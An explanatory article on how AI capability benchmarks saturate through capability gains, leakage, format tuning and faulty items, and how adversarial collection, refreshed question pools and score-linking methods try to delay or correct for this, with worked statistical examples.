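# AI capability tests designed to resist saturation: how they work, how long they last and what they cost

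## What saturation is and why AI tests wear out

A capability benchmark is a standard test of what an AI system can do. Each question or task in the test is called an item. The grader determines whether an answer is right, and it can be an answer key, a program that runs the submitted code, or a second AI model that follows a marking guide. The score is usually the percentage of items the system gets right, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by score.

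MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which dates from 2020, is a simple test made up of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. SWE-bench Verified, which the AI developer OpenAI published in August 2024, is more elaborate. It has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the system receives a description of a fault and the unfixed code. It has to write a fix, and it succeeds if the repaired code passes a set of tests that the system never saw.

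People run benchmarks to compare systems, to track progress from year to year, and to support claims that a system falls below some threshold of danger. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten member governments and blocs, lists comparing models and assessing cyber misuse risk as typical reasons. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that suits organisations short of time, expertise or money, but adds that they cannot meet every objective an evaluator might have.

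### Saturation, stagnation and headroom

A test is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both conditions in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. If the top systems are statistically indistinguishable but score well below the maximum, the test has only stagnated, and a new kind of system may still score higher. The definition does not depend on human-level performance, because two systems can both beat the average person and still differ measurably.

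A test's effective ceiling is the score a system would get by answering every item correctly. It is often below 100%, because such a system loses marks on any item with a wrong answer in the key. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and that ceiling.

MMLU scores rose until the test saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the effective ceiling is near 93%. GPT-4.1 therefore had about three points left to gain, rather than the ten its score suggests. Leading systems have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough that chance could account for their order.

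Useful life is the time from a test's release until it is saturated, withdrawn or replaced, which can happen at very different times. According to Lee, MMLU saturated around 2024, but companies kept reporting scores for a while afterwards. The date when developers stop reporting scores is a poor substitute for the date of saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, but also that a developer may omit a test because it is expensive or the result is unflattering.

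To tell saturation from stagnation, evaluators need to know the highest achievable score on a test, and they rarely do. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in. When progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, either the systems were stuck on harder problems or scores were close to the test's ceiling. To find out which, OpenAI had to have engineers review the failed problems one by one.

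### A worked example

If a test has 100 items and the grader rejects the correct answer on 8 of them, the effective ceiling is 92. If system A scores 90 and system B scores 91, B has one point of headroom.

The scores alone don't show whether B is better than A, because the 100 items are a sample of all the questions that might have been written, and another sample would have produced slightly different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error, which measures this variation. For a score *s* (as a fraction) on *n* items, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For A this is √(0.90 × 0.10/100) = 0.030, or 3.0 points, and for B it is 2.9 points.

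If the two scores came from separate samples of items, the standard error of the gap would be √(3.0² + 2.9²), or about 4.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 7 points in A's favour to 9 points in B's. But A and B answered the same items, so they can be compared item by item, which is more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared systems in pairs on many tests and found that the standard error of the gap is typically about the same as that of a single score. Here that is about 3 points, which narrows the interval to roughly 5 points in A's favour to 7 points in B's.

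If both systems miss all 8 faulty items, A missed two sound items and B missed one, so their ranking depends on at most three questions.

A bigger test would reduce the noise but would not add headroom. By Wang's rule of thumb, a one-point gap at this level would need around 3,500 items to reach 95% confidence. If 8% of those items were also faulty, the ceiling would still be 92%, and B would still be one point below it.

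### Four causes of wear

The most welcome cause of saturation is that systems really become able to do the test items. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, counts three such jumps. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do most of the easier question-answering tasks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then saturated several mathematics tests. More recently, coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, became good enough to finish tasks that test builders had considered difficult.

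A benchmark posted online can also end up in the data used to train later models, which may then recall answers they could not have worked out. This is called contamination, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) documents it in models from three companies. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new line of code and the line numbers where it belonged. OpenAI also found signs that models do better on problems they have seen, but it did not measure how much this raised their scores.

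Developers can tune a system to a test's format without training it on leaked items. If every task is a small repair to a Python project with hidden tests, practice on thousands of similar repairs may raise the score more than it improves general programming skill. The evidence for this third cause is more indirect. The International Network's guide warns that training on a benchmark's format, not only its contents, can inflate scores. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 language-model tests and found that older ones tend to be more saturated, which they read as consistent with repeated tuning against a fixed target. However, they did not observe the tuning itself, and systems have also had more time to improve since the older tests were released.

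The fourth cause is faulty items, which lower the highest achievable score from the start. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models, o3, did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. For example, one problem's hidden tests called a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. If no sound solution could pass those 82 problems, the highest achievable score on the 500-item test was about 84%, and most of the 19 points between the best score and 100% were unattainable. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

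*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many of these faults to answers that builders copied from an older dataset without checking, to mechanical labelling rules, and to questions with no single best answer. Such faults can also cause a test to rank systems in the wrong order. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a database-query test in which correcting the items changed the ranking of the methods.

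The causes interact, so it is hard to tell from a score which ones produced it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning shows that the parameter came from its memory of the project's release notes. Leakage can therefore raise a score above the effective ceiling.

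OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, but in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, no system should score much above 70% on merit. Yet the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. This is partly because some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. In other cases a system may guess an unstated requirement or remember it. The share of broken tasks therefore gives only a rough idea of the maximum score, and an auditor has to know whether each fault raises or lowers scores.

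### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral in itself. If a test measures the skill it claims to measure, near-maximum scores from many systems show that those systems have mastered the task. Burnham goes further and says that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He thinks even a test that systems max out on the day of its release is worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

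By 2024, MMLU had shown whether AI systems could handle its kind of exam question, and that answer still holds. But saturated scores can't settle some other questions. Scores of 90 and 91 don't help a buyer choose the better of two systems. A forecaster can't use scores near the ceiling to tell whether progress sped up last year, because they would look the same either way. And a developer can't rule out a dangerous skill with a test its system passes, even if the test was too easy for a pass to be strong evidence of that skill.

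### Which design acts on which cause

Test builders have several ways to put saturation off, and each acts mainly on one cause of wear.

| Design | How it works | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collection | Authors write items by searching for ones that a current model gets wrong. | Growing capability |
| Refreshed pool | The owner replaces or extends the items on a schedule, usually with material newer than the models' training data. | Leakage |
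| Private test set | The owner keeps the items from the public and from developers, and computes the scores itself. | Leakage |
| Expert exam | Specialists write and check items at the edge of human knowledge. | Growing capability |
| Task time horizon | Evaluators time skilled people on each task and estimate the length of task that a system completes half the time. | Growing capability |
| Other open scales | Builders score systems on a quantity with no fixed maximum, such as the size of program a system can rebuild. | Growing capability |

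Keeping test questions secret or replacing them regularly does little to prevent saturation when a system can do the work. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that scores models on data they cannot have seen before. This keeps high scores meaningful but doesn't make them less likely. Harder questions do make high scores less likely, but they leak as easily as simple ones once they are online. Open scales have no fixed top score, but they still need tasks hard enough to measure the best system. Lee reports that by early 2026 the research group METR had so few such tasks left that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

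The table has no row for tuning to a test's format. Refreshing the test should counter this tuning if the new items differ in kind and not just in content. Replacing one Python repair task with another leaves the format as easy to learn as before. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates partly to counter tuning to the format.

None of the six designs addresses faulty items, and some may select for them. OpenAI chose the 138 problems in its first audit because a strong model kept failing them, and more than half were defective. It did not audit the other 362, so the defect rates of the two groups can't be compared. But a model can fail an item because it is hard or because it is broken, so a builder who keeps the items a model fails will collect both kinds.

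## Adversarial benchmarks: collecting items that current models fail

In adversarial collection, other people check each item a model fails before it enters the test, to separate hard items from broken ones. An early and widely used example is ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a short passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Guessing scores 33%.

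### The loop, step by step

Each crowd worker, hired through an online marketplace, received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement to fit that label. A model immediately labelled the statement, and the worker saw the probability it assigned to each label. If the model got the label right, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds. If the model got it wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed.

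In one item from the second round, the passage contrasts melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged weapons, used at a distance. The worker needed an incorrect statement and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled it correct, but two of the three people who checked it agreed with the worker, so the item stayed.

After each round, the researchers built a test set from verified failures only. The other items, including many that the model had got right, became training data for a new model, which was used in the next round. Some workers wrote only test items, so that a system could not raise its score by learning their writing habits.

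| Round | Model in the loop | Training items | Test items | Attempts ending in a verified failure | Mean time per verified item | Best score in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.33% | 199 seconds | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.07% | 355 seconds | 50.7% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.60% | 284 seconds | 48.3% |

BERT and RoBERTa were leading language models of the time. In rounds 2 and 3, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, which made it harder for workers to exploit the oddities of a single copy. Round 3 also added news, fiction and transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, round 3's verified failure rate was 6.92%, so the model had kept improving. The best scores in the table come from models trained on ANLI's training data. The same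 models scored about 90% on MNLI, an older inference test that workers wrote without testing their items against a model.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of contest for reading comprehension. Workers wrote questions about a Wikipedia passage and marked the words that answered them. The researchers ran the exercise three times, each time with a stronger model (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa), and collected 12,000 questions per model. Workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44.0%.

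How long each set stayed hard depended largely on the strength of the model in the loop. Bartolo and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On the questions workers wrote against BiDAF, RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 74.1, already close to the human score of 78.5 in the paper that introduced the set. On the questions written against RoBERTa, the best model scored 54.2 and people scored 73.7.

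### From two datasets to a platform

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the loop into a public website. Their idea was to plan for saturation: once models mastered one round, the owners of a task would put better models in the loop and open another. It started with four tasks:

- natural language inference, with 4 rounds and 170,294 examples, most of them from ANLI
- question answering, with 2 rounds and 36,406 examples, starting from Beat the AI
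- sentiment analysis, with 3 rounds and 19,975 examples
- hate speech detection, with 4 rounds and 41,255 examples

The newer tasks changed who wrote the items and how. For sentiment analysis, some workers edited a sentence from a real review while others wrote from scratch, and the edited sentences were more varied. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. In about half of the entries from the later rounds, the analysts also made a minimal change that flipped the correct label, to find the model's boundary between hateful and non-hateful text.

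Adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming until *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced the work to writing a short configuration file. The file lists the inputs, outputs and metrics, and the software generates the pages where people write and check items. By then the platform had 24 tasks, 38 rounds of collection, 5,595 crowd workers and 559,229 examples. But some tasks did not use Dynabench to collect items that models fail. The organisers of a translation competition used it to host and rank models, and had not collected any data there. In an image-labelling task, participants uploaded training data, and the platform trained models on it and scored them.

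### Why better models make the loop slower

If an attempt takes *t* minutes and a fraction *p* of attempts end in a verified failure, a usable item takes *t*/*p* minutes on average. At two minutes per attempt, an item takes 20 minutes when *p* is 10% and 200 minutes when *p* is 1%. In ANLI, *p* fell from 18.33% to 8.07% between the first two rounds, so the expected number of attempts per usable item rose from 5.5 to 12.4.

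Checking gets harder too. In ANLI's first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of attempts, and checkers confirmed about 62% of these apparent failures. In the second round they confirmed only 49%. The model had improved, but writers still produced statements that did not clearly fit their assigned label. Unconfirmed failures fell from 11.4% of attempts in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2, while confirmed failures fell much more.

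Suppose that every 100 attempts against a much stronger model produced 9 bad items and only 1 real failure. People would have to check ten apparent failures to find one usable item, which would take at least 20 readings with two checkers per item. If the checkers wrongly passed one bad item in ten, about 47% of the test items would be faulty, compared with about 10% at round 2's rates. An expert who reviewed 500 ANLI items from each round found only 3–4% of them ambiguous or debatable, but those items were collected against models that still failed fairly often.

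Having a model write the items would make attempts cheap, but the items would still need checking. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had GPT-5.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick write new inference items. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the 316 that nobody had flagged and whose labels all matched the intended answer. They were not looking for items that models fail. A search for failures would also pick out items with wrong labels, so the checkers would receive a larger share of faulty items.

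### Items that fit one model too closely

A model may fail an item because of a quirk of its own rather than a weakness that other models share. Bartolo and colleagues tested this by retraining the three models they had used to collect items, on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models had given no exactly correct answers on their own test sets. The retrained BERT got 18.9% right, RoBERTa 16.1% and BiDAF 11.6%, so the original failures on those items depended on chance in a single training run.

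Such items can also distort comparisons between models. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa with XLNet after training both on the same data. RoBERTa led by 73.8% to 67.6% on round 1, which workers had written to fool BERT. XLNet led by 48.3% to 44.4% on round 3, where the target was RoBERTa. RoBERTa was also ahead on MNLI, so it probably trailed on round 3 partly because those items were written to fool it.

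Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem on a larger scale by using an algorithm to select items. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the text, removes the items that most of them get right, and repeats this until few easy items remain. Builders of expert exams may screen their questions against models in a similar way. The researchers ran the algorithm on four existing tests, using each of 18 models in turn, and then scored all 18 on the remaining items.

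The filtered tests were much harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and almost every model ranked several places lower on the set it had filtered. Part of this instability is noise, because small differences can change the ranking when scores all fall between 35% and 45%. Stronger filters also left more items on which the original human labellers had disagreed, and Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Their evidence on human-written sets is more limited, because only ANLI and Beat the AI were available and only two of the 18 models had been used to build them.

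The usual remedy is to collect items using several different models. Kiela and colleagues did this in Dynabench's fourth natural language inference round, which used two architectures. They conceded that no group of current models can represent future ones, but argued that models were probably good enough by then for their combined failures to be a fair approximation. Phang and colleagues agree that a mixed group might make rankings more stable, but it would not reduce the share of disputed items, because selecting items with any of the models they tried favored disputed ones.

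### What a score on failures means

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting current models' failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A model would score zero on a test made entirely of its own mistakes, whether it normally answers 60% or 99% of questions correctly.

Building a test from items that current models fail can reward a new model for being different rather than better. Say an old model and a new one each get 900 of 1,000 ordinary questions right, and they share only 20 of their 100 mistakes. A test made of the old model's mistakes would give it 0% and the new model 80%, although they are equally accurate on the original questions. The test leaves out the new model's other 80 mistakes. Bowman and Dahl also point out that the method drops questions on skills the old model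 has mastered, so a later model could lose one of those skills without losing any points.

Kiela and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend scoring models on every past round and on good fixed tests. That would catch lost skills and put the 80% in context, but the fixed tests would then be the main measure of overall ability. Bowman and Dahl would reserve adversarial methods for occasional competitions, in which people try to find valid failures in several systems and compare how hard each one is to beat. The failure rate would then be the score, and it could fairly rank systems tested by the same people for the same amount of time.

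More rounds might improve coverage, because writers have to look for new weaknesses once a retrained model has learned the old ones. Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, using a small, fixed set of passages and at least 20 rounds of collection. They compared the result with data that workers had written without a model. According to Phang and colleagues, models trained over many such rounds performed better. This supports using repeated rounds to collect training data, but it is weaker evidence for using them to build tests, since a varied dataset may still rank models unfairly.

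However, in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model in the loop. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on a varied collection of tests from other domains. Adversarial questions therefore seem to differ in kind from ordinary ones, so it is risky to treat a score on them as a measure of general question answering.

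### ANLI seven years later

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI when it had only a few examples to learn from, as Kiela and colleagues note. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported these averages over the three rounds:

| Model | ANLI score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
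| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

ANLI therefore still separates many models built several generations after the ones its writers tried to fool. If the 3–4% of debatable items were its only faults, the highest meaningful score would be around 96%, about 18 points above the best of these scores. But only Grok reasoned before answering, and it was tested on only the first 400 items of each task, so its small lead over Qwen may be due to chance. The list has no model from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI's only entry dates from 2024. The strongest reasoning models could score much higher and closer together.

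Beat the AI also remains hard for smaller models. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models of up to about 30 billion parameters. The best, Gemma 3 27B, reached an F1 of 68.5 with 48 worked examples in its prompt. People in the original study scored 74 to 79.

ANLI also contains fewer shortcuts than MNLI, even for models that did not exist when people wrote it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the items and measured how much of its above-chance score each model kept. A model that falls from 75% to 45% on a three-way test, for instance, keeps (45 − 33.3)/(75 − 33.3), or 28%. Models that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Many MNLI items contain words such as "not" that hint at the answer even without the nouns.

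Nie and colleagues planned to respond to saturation by collecting another round. Yet both of the 2026 studies used test items from the original three rounds, which have been public since 2019, so in practice the benchmark has become a fixed test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for these items. They found the Wikipedia passages for more than 70% of the items in rounds 1 and 2, but only 1–4% of the longer statements that workers had written about those passages.

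## Refreshed question pools: replacing items faster than they leak

Each new round of ANLI needed crowd workers to write thousands of statements and other people to check them. A refreshed pool instead uses material that people produce for other reasons, such as programming contests, bug reports, news articles and scientific papers. Its builders turn this material into items that a program can grade, and they record when each item first appeared. An evaluator can then score a model only on items newer than its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, so the model can't have memorised them.

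### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. Software copies each new problem and its contest date. The benchmark leaves out problems that contain images or accept several correct outputs, because those are hard to grade automatically. Thousands of people enter the contests, which helps expose unclear wording and mistakes in the problems.

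The model has to write a program that gives the right output on every hidden test, of which there are about 17 per problem on average. AtCoder publishes its tests but LeetCode does not, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate valid inputs. Each model makes ten attempts at a problem, and its score on that problem is the share of attempts that pass. In three other tasks, the model repairs a program that failed, predicts what a program will output, or works out the right output for a problem without seeing any code.

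By May 2024 the pool held 511 problems: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. The clearest signs of leakage were on LeetCode. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September, the month of its release. With only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, a monthly score could easily vary by 20 points by chance, but not by 60. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its stated cutoff. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

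GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no sharp drop. On AtCoder problems, every model's scores stayed fairly level, including those of DeepSeek's models. The amount of leakage therefore seems to depend on the website as well as the model.

New problems can also show when a developer has tuned a model to an older test's format. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, a fixed test of short programming exercises, but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Proprietary models and models without further tuning scored about the same on both, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

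### Leakage or harder problems?

A model's score might also fall after its cutoff because the newer problems are harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates the two explanations by using control models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ends after the newest problem in the pool. The method has three steps:

1. Take the problems published within 160 days of the tested model's cutoff. For GPT-4o, this gives about 207 problems before the cutoff and 194 after it.
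2. Measure how far the tested model's score falls from the first group to the second, and do the same for the controls.
3. Subtract the controls' fall from the tested model's fall.

The controls could have seen the problems in both groups, so a fall in their scores should mostly reflect difficulty. If the tested model fell from 50% to 38% and the controls fell from 80% to 75%, leakage would account for about 7 points of the tested model's 12-point drop.

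For one version of DeepSeek-V3, the remainder was 5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The effect was larger when the researchers set the dividing line in April or May 2024 than when they set it at the model's actual cutoff in July. They did not claim to have found leakage at the cutoff. They suggested that solutions from that spring's contests might have been spread through the training data.

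*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study, which found that models did better on older Codeforces problems that appeared more often on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A change in the problems' difficulty at the cutoff date would not produce that pattern.

Filtering by date has its own weaknesses. The *LiveCodeBench* article on the systems-analysis.ru wiki notes that a published cutoff may cover only one stage of training, while later stages use newer data. Some developers publish no cutoff, so Jain and colleagues use the model's release date instead, which is safer but leaves fewer problems to test on.

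### LiveBench

LiveBench covers more subjects. It began with 18 tasks in six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. For one language task, a program inserts spelling mistakes into the summary of a recent scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. The original text is the answer key. In other tasks, models put the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot back in order or solve logic puzzles that a program generates. Every question has an answer that software can check, so the test needs no AI judge.

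All models answer the same questions, whatever their training cutoffs. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, and so the whole pool in about six months. They keep new questions private for the first month. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first, and aim for the top models to get between 30% and 70% of each task right. The best model in the 2024 paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 64.7%. Since most of the questions are public at any given time, a model trained on very recent web pages could still have seen many of them.

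The order of the models hardly changed over two updates, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions (1 means an identical order). But most questions stayed the same each time: the first update added 90 questions to about 910, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. The correlation is therefore little evidence of whether the ranking would hold if every question were replaced. The average score of the models that took every version fell by about 1.2%, so the new questions were slightly harder.

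### Software faults

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen to a programming test that nobody refreshes. OpenAI stopped recommending it after the February 2026 audit found leaked problems and faulty tests, but scores kept rising. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists 86.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That is above the audit's suggested ceiling of about 84%, so leakage may account for some of the passes.

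*SWE-rebench* (2025) refreshes its question pool by automatically collecting new programming tasks from GitHub, where users report faults and developers fix them. Its team runs every model itself, using the same prompts and the same simple agent program, which lets a model reason, act and read the result in turn. This makes models easier to compare, because a model's score also depends on the software around it. But the agent does not use the built-in tool-calling features that some models have, so the scores may understate what those models can do with tools designed for them.

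Fresh tasks reduce leakage, but their tests can still be faulty because developers write them to check their own fixes. OpenAI found such tests in SWE-bench Verified. Even LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems, has a published list of errors, according to systems-analysis.ru.

### Mathematics contests and future events

*MathArena* (2025) uses problems from new mathematics competitions. Its software extracts the problems and official answers, collects solutions from each model, and checks the final answers. *MathArena* tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests held in 2025 and confirmed that leakage had affected earlier mathematics tests. Scores from a single contest are imprecise because contests are short. These averaged about 23 problems each, and a score of 80% on 23 problems has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

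*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using questions about future events, whose answers do not exist when the models respond. Its pool of 1,000 automatically generated questions is updated regularly. Expert forecasters and members of the public also made forecasts on a random sample of 200 questions. Evaluators don't need to know a model's training cutoff, because no model can have seen the answers in its training data, but they have to wait for the events before they can score it.

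A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, but even a perfect forecaster can't expect to reach zero. If the true chance is 70%, the best possible forecast scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. The best achievable score on such a test therefore depends on how predictable the events are, which nobody knows exactly. Human forecasts on the same questions are a more practical standard.

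Some of the questions are also rather trivial. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, criticises ForecastBench for asking about the ratings of chess players, and a rival series run by the forecasting website Metaculus for asking about podcast rankings. A model could do well on these by extending a recent trend, so success on them is weaker evidence that it could forecast a war or an election.

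### Comparing scores from different batches

Suppose model A scores 60% on a pool's March batch and model B scores 66% on its June batch. An unchanged reference model scores 60% in March and 70% in June, so the June questions were easier. A matched the reference model and B fell 4 points short of it, so B is behind despite its higher score.

The simplest way to put B on the March scale is to subtract 10 points, which gives 56%. This works badly near the top. It would turn 96% into 86%, but an easier batch probably didn't add 10 points to the score of a model that gets almost everything right.

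A common alternative is to convert each score *s* into log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and subtract on that scale. The reference model's log-odds rose from 0.41 to 0.85, a shift of 0.44. Subtracting 0.44 from B's log-odds of 0.66 leaves 0.22, which converts back to 56%. The same adjustment would lower a score of 96% to 94%.

The correction also adds noise. White and colleagues expected to run each model on about 200 questions a month. With batches of that size, the gap between each model and the reference has a standard error of about 3.4 points, by Wang's rule that the gap between two models has about the same standard error as a single score. The comparison between A and B combines both gaps, so its standard error is about 4.8 points. With a measured deficit of 4 points, B could be anywhere from 13 points behind A to 5 points ahead. Showing that the deficit was not due to chance would take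 more than 1,000 questions per batch.

#### Re-running reference models

LiveBench's owners planned to keep 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and run them on the new questions at each update. This let them see that the questions had become harder. But companies withdraw old models from their services, and outsiders then can't run them on new questions.

Evaluators can keep their own copies of models whose files are public. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an index, uses one such model, Qwen3 235B, to play the customer in a test of customer-service agents. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives long-term availability as one reason for this choice.

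An old reference model may also become too weak to be useful. In the LiveCodeBench results that systems-analysis.ru reproduces, GPT-4o solved only 4.2% of the hard problems. If the next batch of hard problems were much harder, GPT-4o's score could fall by at most 4.2 points, while a stronger model's might fall by 20.

Evaluators can replace the reference model from time to time, running the old and new ones together on at least one batch. Error accumulates when a comparison spans several corrections. If each monthly correction had an independent error of 2 points, a comparison across 12 would have an error of 2 × √12, or about 7 points.

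#### Sharing items between batches

The other remedy is to put some of the same questions in both batches. If A and B have answered 100 shared questions, an evaluator can compare them on those and use the result to estimate how much easier the rest of the June batch was. This works even if A is no longer available, because the evaluator can use its saved answers.

But by June, the shared questions are at least three months old. If B's developer trained it on them, B will do better on them than its ability warrants. The rest of the June batch will then look harder than it is, and the correction will favour B. Shared questions work best when they stay secret, but then they need the protections of a private test set. LiveBench has plenty of overlap from month to month, but most of the shared questions are public. Once every question has been replaced, a new model also has no questions in common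 with a model that became unavailable before the change.

ForecastBench can't reuse questions once their answers are known, because a newer model might have learned the answers. It can compare models that forecast at the same time, but to compare models from different periods, it needs some of the same forecasters, human or AI, to keep answering new questions.

Without a link between versions, it is safest to compare scores only within one version. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page notes that each release fixes the tasks and grading rules, so scores within that release are comparable. Even small changes can affect comparability. When Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answers in a 100-question test of long-document reading and changed the grading, it warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

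### Fresh questions can still be too easy

Jain and colleagues kept the hardest problems out of LiveCodeBench. They used AtCoder's beginner contests and Codeforces' two easiest divisions, and removed problems above a set difficulty rating. This made sense in 2024, when GPT-4o solved 88.3% of the easy problems but only 33.2% of the medium ones. However, applying the same rules to later problems keeps them at roughly the same level. Once a model can solve nearly everything at that level, it will also solve nearly all of the next batch, even if it has never seen the problems.

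The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, has new problems every year but has not stayed difficult for AI. Doroshenko lists 2026 contest scores of 99.2% for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 96.4% for the previous leader, Kimi K2.6. The problems had been public for some months, so leakage may have raised the scores, but a new contest of the same difficulty would probably leave little room for higher ones.

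In January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench and the 2025 edition of this contest from its index, along with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reported that the new selection lowered the best score on the index from 73 to 50. Artificial Analysis now lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy test and no longer reports scores on it.

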